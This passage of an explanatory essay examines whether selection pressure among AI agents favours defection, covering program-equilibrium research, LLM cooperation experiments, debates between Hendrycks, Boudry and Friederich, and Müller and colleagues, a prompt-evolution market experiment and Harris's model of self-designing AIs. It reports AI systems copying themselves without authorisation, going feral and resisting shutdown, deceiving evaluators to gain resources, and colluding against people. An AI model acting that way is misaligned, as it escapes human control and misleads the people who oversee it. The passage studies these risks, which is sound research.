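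Tennenholtz extended this to other games. The result is much like the folk theorem for repeated games, except that the punishment comes in the same round as the offence.

The program is fragile, however, because it defects on any opponent whose text differs from its own, even by an extra space. Suppose 60% of a population runs one version, 40% runs another that behaves the same way, and agents meet at random. The two versions defect on each other, so the first averages 2.2 points and the second 1.8. Selection then spreads the more common version even though neither is better.

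Other programs respond to what the partner's code does instead of how it is written. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed one that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates its partner playing against it and copies the result. Two such programs don't simulate each other forever, because one of the simulations eventually cooperates outright. That move is then copied back through the chain of simulations, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time and averages 1.2 points. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* found that programs of this general kind can support many more outcomes, but can't match Tennenholtz's full result unless they share a source of random numbers.

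*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof instead of simulation. Its agents choose their moves based on what they can prove about the other agent's code. They can cooperate with agents whose code differs from theirs, and they never cooperate with one that defects on them.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can play this way. The models first predicted from a program's code whether it would keep cooperating for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84% of the time, even after the researchers had scrambled the names in the code. Agents built on Kimi K2 then wrote programs that could read their opponents' programs, and revised their own programs over ten rounds. The researchers told some agents to maximise their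 payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive instruction, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, where taking a coin of the partner's colour hurts the partner, the plain payoff-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. So selection didn't always favour the cooperative instruction, even though the programs could read each other's code. But the programs examined their opponents' code mainly in the first round of writing, so this was a weak test of cooperation that depends on reading code.

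Most AI agents aren't short programs of this kind. Developers can publish a model's weights, but nobody can yet tell from the weights what the model will do in every case. A user could have an agent write a short program and commit to running it, as in these experiments, but the partner would still need proof that this program was making the decisions.

### Cooperation based on similarity

Even without reading any code, an agent may know that its partner usually decides as it does. Suppose that if the agent switched from defecting to cooperating, it would expect its partner to switch too with probability *s*. It would expect to gain *sb* and lose *c* by switching, so cooperating looks better when *s* exceeds *c*/*b*.

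This is the same formula as Nowak's condition for relatedness, but *r* and *s* measure different things. Relatedness, *r*, concerns which agents meet, and it affects what spreads whether or not the agents know about it. The probability *s* concerns what an agent can infer from its own choice. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should treat its choice as evidence of what its partner will do, so a high *s* gives it a reason to cooperate. Under causal decision theory, it should consider only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't cause its partner's, so it should defect in a single round however similar the two are.

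In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar they were to their partner, then had them play a single prisoner's dilemma in which *c*/*b* was one-half. Six of the models always defected at a score of 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached a level somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score and tended to reason about its partner as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. Kundu and colleagues also cite evaluations by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory.

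A similarity score gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if it predicts what the partner will do in the game. The researchers therefore told five of the models that the scores came either from tests of moral judgement or decision-making, or from coin tosses or die rolls. The source made little difference to most of them, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to random scores much as they did to meaningful ones. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified the random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100%.

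When the models judged similarity themselves, after reading each other's answers and explanations, they usually rated other models as highly similar, even on a hard knowledge test where their answers often differed. Models that cooperate on such weak evidence are easy to exploit. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a defector that presents a false similarity score to such a partner gets 3 points, and the partner gets −1. Unless agents or platforms verify the scores, selection would favour agents that fake them.

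## Whether AI systems are under this kind of selection

The researchers who simulated 512 users assumed that people tend to copy assistants that earn more. Premise 3 is the factual claim that real users, developers and markets do this too. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far it holds and what would follow from it.

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection, which *The Selfish Machine* quotes. In plainer words, they are:

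- **Variation.** Individuals differ in their make-up and behaviour.
- **Differential reproduction.** Some variants survive and multiply at higher rates than others.
- **Inheritance.** Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

These conditions apply to nonliving things as well as living ones, whoever or whatever chooses the survivors. They don't determine which traits will spread.

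### What people copy

AI systems can meet the conditions at several levels. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) write that prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-ons that change how a model behaves) can persist from one agent to the next. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that even a model trained from scratch inherits from earlier ones, because developers reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before.

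| What people copy | How new versions arise | How a version spreads |
|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | Developers train, fine-tune or merge models | Developers release it and users choose it |
| **Prompts** | Users or other models rewrite them | Users share and reuse it |
| **Agent set-ups** | Users add tools, and agents edit their own notes or code | Firms install it on more machines |
| **Firms' practices** | Firms try new data, tests or release rules | Rivals imitate it |

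Selection may therefore multiply something other than the agent that reasons. If a user replaces an assistant's prompt with a neighbour's, the same model keeps running under new instructions. A firm's habit of skipping a safety test can spread to its rivals even if nobody copies its models. An assistant that follows premise 5 and defects to keep its place may preserve only the prompt that made it defect.

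Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection has a firm grip on technology of this kind. Firms borrow from many rivals at once and sometimes redesign a product completely, so lines of descent become tangled or break off. Hendrycks thinks it is enough that each version resembles the one before it. An equation by George Price, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives, covers both possibilities. Let *z* be any trait, *f* a variant's fitness and *f̄* the average fitness. From one generation to the next,

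change in the average of *z* = Cov(*f*, *z*)/*f̄* + average change in *z* between an original and its copy.

The covariance, Cov(*f*, *z*), is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term covers everything that happens during copying, from random errors to deliberate redesign.

In the single-round dilemma with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, cooperators average 1.5 points and defectors 3. If users copy agents in proportion to their points, the cooperators' share falls from one-half to one-third. If developers then retrain a quarter of the defectors in the new generation to cooperate, one-sixth of the population switches and the cooperators' share returns to one-half. To hold that share at 90%, developers would have to retrain 37% of the defectors in each new generation. If they retrained more than 40%, cooperators would take over.

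Premise 3 is true in this example, since users copy defectors twice as often as cooperators. But premise 4 can be false, because defectors don't spread if developers correct enough of the copies. Whether developers would do so depends on what they want and whether they can tell which copies defect.

### Competition between firms and between armies

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions and that competition will make the selection strong. Firms and armies that hand more decisions to capable AI will beat those that hold back, and the losers will copy the winners' systems. He expects the winning systems to have weak constraints, such as "don't get caught breaking the law", because these leave more profitable options open. A careful developer who refuses to build such a system can't stop a rival from building one.

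Other traits could help a system spread without making it more useful. Of two similar systems, people are more likely to keep the one that is harder to switch off, perhaps because other work depends on it. They may also keep a system that only appears useful, if they can't check its work.

Although people make all these choices, Hendrycks argues that a manager who has to pick the most competitive system or lose the business has little real choice. He therefore sees no point in separating artificial selection from natural selection here. On his view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". The strength of that selection depends on how quickly the systems change, how many different ones there are and how hard they compete.

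His historical evidence is the move from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that learn for themselves. Developers gave up the ability to inspect and explain their systems in return for better performance. This is good evidence that competition can lead developers to sacrifice a property people value. But the networks that replaced Deep Blue were better at their tasks, not more selfish, so the shift is weak evidence for the rest of his argument.

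Hendrycks also uses "selfish" in an unusual sense, to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. By that definition, an AI that helps other AIs but not people is selfish. He thinks it reasonable to expect AIs to reciprocate with one another and favour their own kind, but leave people out because they have little to offer in return. One of his proposed safeguards relies on such cooperation. A coalition of AIs would restrain any single AI that sought too much power, though he warns that its members might collude against people.

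His argument gives some support to premise 3 but little to premise 4. It predicts that AI systems will exploit people, but they could do that while cooperating with each other.

### The comparison with breeding

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. In *The Selfish Machine*, they accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. The first is any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, in which some variants leave more copies than others, even if people choose the parents. The second is blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents, and they argue that only this kind tends to produce selfish creatures.

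People have bred many kinds of dogs for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. This process involves variation, inheritance and differential reproduction, yet it has produced the opposite of selfishness. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, AI systems are domesticated, because developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw.

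Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not undo this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and an airline with a bad record can lose customers. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aircraft and its makers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders didn't understand heredity for centuries either, and their selection still wasn't blind, even though their crops sometimes turned poisonous.

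The comparison with airlines fails for a social dilemma. Passengers insist on safe aircraft because a crash would harm them, but a user whose assistant overloads a shared service bears very little of the harm. In the public goods game with 64 players, an assistant that withholds one unit leaves its own user better off and reduces the other 63 users' combined payoff by almost two units. Users who choose carefully and in their own interest will therefore choose assistants that withhold.

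Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred some fighting dogs to be vicious to other animals and to anyone except their owner. Such a dog is fully domesticated, and so is an AI assistant that obeys its user but defects against other people's assistants. Domestication gives people some protection from their own AI systems, but it protects them from other people's systems only if someone with an interest in the whole group, such as a regulator or the operator of the service, also controls which systems spread.

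Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money, selection could make them strive to survive and resist being switched off. They call this going feral, as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own. Even then, they think intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

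### Whether people can keep control of copying

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that this control may not last. They discuss evolvable AI, systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In the abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. They also warn that AI can pass on improvements it acquires during use, which would make it evolve much faster than animals do.

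They object to the comparison with livestock because farmers selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easy an animal is to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, and people control animals largely by being smarter than them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess computers have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence about agents that can run code and spend money.

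Müller and his co-authors also point out that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters, whatever the original developer intended. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders produced the many dog breeds, and that varied wishes make AI systems less likely to all end up alike. That is reasonable where users want different things, but it doesn't apply to a wish they share. If every user of a service wants faster results, thousands of independent choices can all favour assistants that push for capacity.

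Boudry adds that an AI that people select for harmful purposes still reflects human intentions, not blind evolution. This matters for whether AI will develop a will to survive or dominate, but it doesn't affect premise 3, which requires only that someone copies higher earners more often, for whatever reason.

The two sides agree most about what would happen if AI systems escaped. Müller and his co-authors compare attempts to control escaped AI to antibiotics, which leave the most resistant bacteria alive. Suppose that each purge deletes 99% of ordinary runaway copies but only half of the resistant ones, and that the survivors then multiply back to the original number. If one copy in a million is resistant at the start, resistant copies make up 11% of the population after three purges and 86% after four. Boudry accepts that something like this would happen, and finds it plausible that some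 AI systems will eventually go feral. He expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI would help to hunt down the rest.

Boudry also wrote a commentary for the journal, "Domesticated, not feral" (July 2026). He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called the authors' view of how close it is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. They argued that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by what it does in tests, and tests miss rare failures. For instance, a system that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a trial.

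Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. Copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions, since the copies must also differ in ways that affect how many further copies they leave. But the experiments weaken Boudry's argument that the danger is distant, because that argument depends on people controlling reproduction.

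Rana and Singh propose to replace the argument about labels with a check of five properties:

- Agents can start new copies of themselves.
- Their prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next.
- Something varies these, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Something selects among the results, such as benchmarks, engagement or market performance.
- The agents can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or a cloud account.

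The assistants on the shared service have every property except the first, because their users do the copying. This puts them in a breeder scenario, where defection can still spread unless those who control the copying choose cooperative assistants.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to record which earlier versions the agents' prompts, memories, tools and models came from. With such records, researchers could test premise 3 directly by comparing how much each version earned with how often people copied it. Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich report no such comparison and rely largely on analogies with animals and older technologies. Until someone makes one, premise 3 is more plausible for prompts and agent set-ups than for model weights. Users can easily change prompts and set-ups once they see a neighbour's results, whereas a few developers choose model weights by many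 criteria besides earnings.

### A market whose rules no agent knew

Much of this dispute is about whether AI will become selfish. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject that focus in "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous" (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026). An experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows how selection can produce a bad result without any selfish agent.

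In one experiment, simulated markets of 20 agents ran for 25 rounds. Every agent used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in its prompt. In each round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, which combined two products of five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

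An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. They didn't tell the agents or the rewriting model what the market rewarded. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback.

A third version had no payments. In each round, the researchers removed two randomly chosen agents and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. Prompts still varied and passed from agent to agent, but success did not affect which agents were removed or copied. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

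| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines for errors** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Charges per token** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **No payments** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. An average agent lost about 215 units a round under fines and 209 under charges, so it went bankrupt in the fifth round. To break even, it had to be right 80% of the time under fines or write no more than 100 tokens under charges. By the last round, the average agent under fines made a profit of about 70 units, while the average agent under charges still lost 60.

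The version without payments measures the second term of Price's equation, the change caused by copying alone. If rewriting alone made answers longer and more accurate, comparing the first and last rounds overstates the effect of selection under fines and understates it under charges. At the end, accuracy was 27 percentage points higher under fines than without payments, and 57 points lower under charges. The difference in tokens between fines and no payments was small enough that it could be due to chance.

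Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged agents for writing, although that market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy directly. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.82), because the model does better when it works through the steps. Prompts that discouraged working saved money and so were copied more often. This made the covariance between fitness and accuracy in Price's equation negative, so accuracy fell along with length. Late prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the other market included "Double-check your calculations". In eight of the ten runs with charges, all the agents at the end descended from a single founder.

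Selection worked here without the agents understanding it, which supports the part of premise 4 about what agents understand. No agent could have decided to write less in order to survive, because none knew the rule. The model was no worse at arithmetic in the last round than in the first, because the researchers had changed only its instructions. A user who saw only the final agents might well have concluded that they were lazy or cheating their customers.

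The experiment did not test premise 3, because the researchers built the copying rule into the market. It also did not test cooperation, because the agents competed for survival and copies but never dealt with one another, and none could give up anything to help another.

Charging for tokens could lead to defection in a way that the argument from selection leaves out. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real systems charge for tokens or limit them. An assistant that checks how its partners behaved last time probably writes more than one that doesn't. If so, a charge per token could remove reciprocators even from a repeated game in which reciprocating earns more points, provided the tokens saved by not reciprocating are worth more than those extra points. Adding a repeated prisoner's dilemma to the same market, with and without the charge, would test this.

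### Successors that AI systems design

In that market, a model rewrote prompts without trying to improve them, but more capable systems may design their successors on purpose. Harris models this as a branching tree of programs, in which each program proposes new ones with fixed probabilities that people can't alter. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and that amount is the program's fitness.

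Controlling fitness in this way doesn't guarantee progress. If each program proposes only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, people have nothing better to choose. A program's own fitness also matters less in the long run than its descendants' fitness. Suppose one program triples its line in the first generation but designs successors that only replace themselves. A rival and all its successors double their line each generation. If both lines start with one copy, after two generations the rival's has four copies and the first program's has three.

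Harris then proves that average fitness approaches the highest level any program can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself, so the population can't lose the fitness the original reached.

This becomes a problem if people judge the programs themselves and a program can gain resources by deceiving them. Harris treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deception. Both parts then rise to their highest reachable levels, however small the gain from deception. Suppose an honest program receives 10 units of computing power and an equally capable deceptive one receives 12. If each starts as half the population, the honest program falls to 14% after ten generations and to 1% after 25.

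The result depends on several assumptions besides the limit on fitness and the locked copies:

- Capability and deception contribute separately to fitness, and the contributions add up.
- A deceptive program is neither more nor less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor.
- Programs don't communicate, respond to one another or to people, or combine parts of different designs.

Deception also has to bring a net gain. If evaluators caught the deceptive program more than one time in six and then gave it nothing, it would average less than 10 units and die out. Boudry believes AI companies already retrain models that behave deceptively. Retraining would have the same effect if the companies caught enough of these models. Müller and colleagues doubt that behavioural tests can catch the rare and dangerous cases.

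Harris suggests allocating resources by automatic tests instead of human judgement, so that programs gain nothing by misleading people. He acknowledges that programs could still find ways to score well without doing useful work. Objective measures can produce very bad results. In the market that charged per token, nobody could avoid the charge by persuasion, but accuracy still fell to 10%.

The model can't show whether defectors would spread among AI systems that design their successors, because its programs never interact. But people who set the fitness of interacting agents would face a similar choice. If they allocate computing power by each agent's own score in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains by defecting on its partner, and defection can spread without anyone deceiving an evaluator. If they allocate it to pairs by combined score, two cooperators get the most, because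 they score 6 points together, compared with 5 for a mixed pair and 2 for two defectors.
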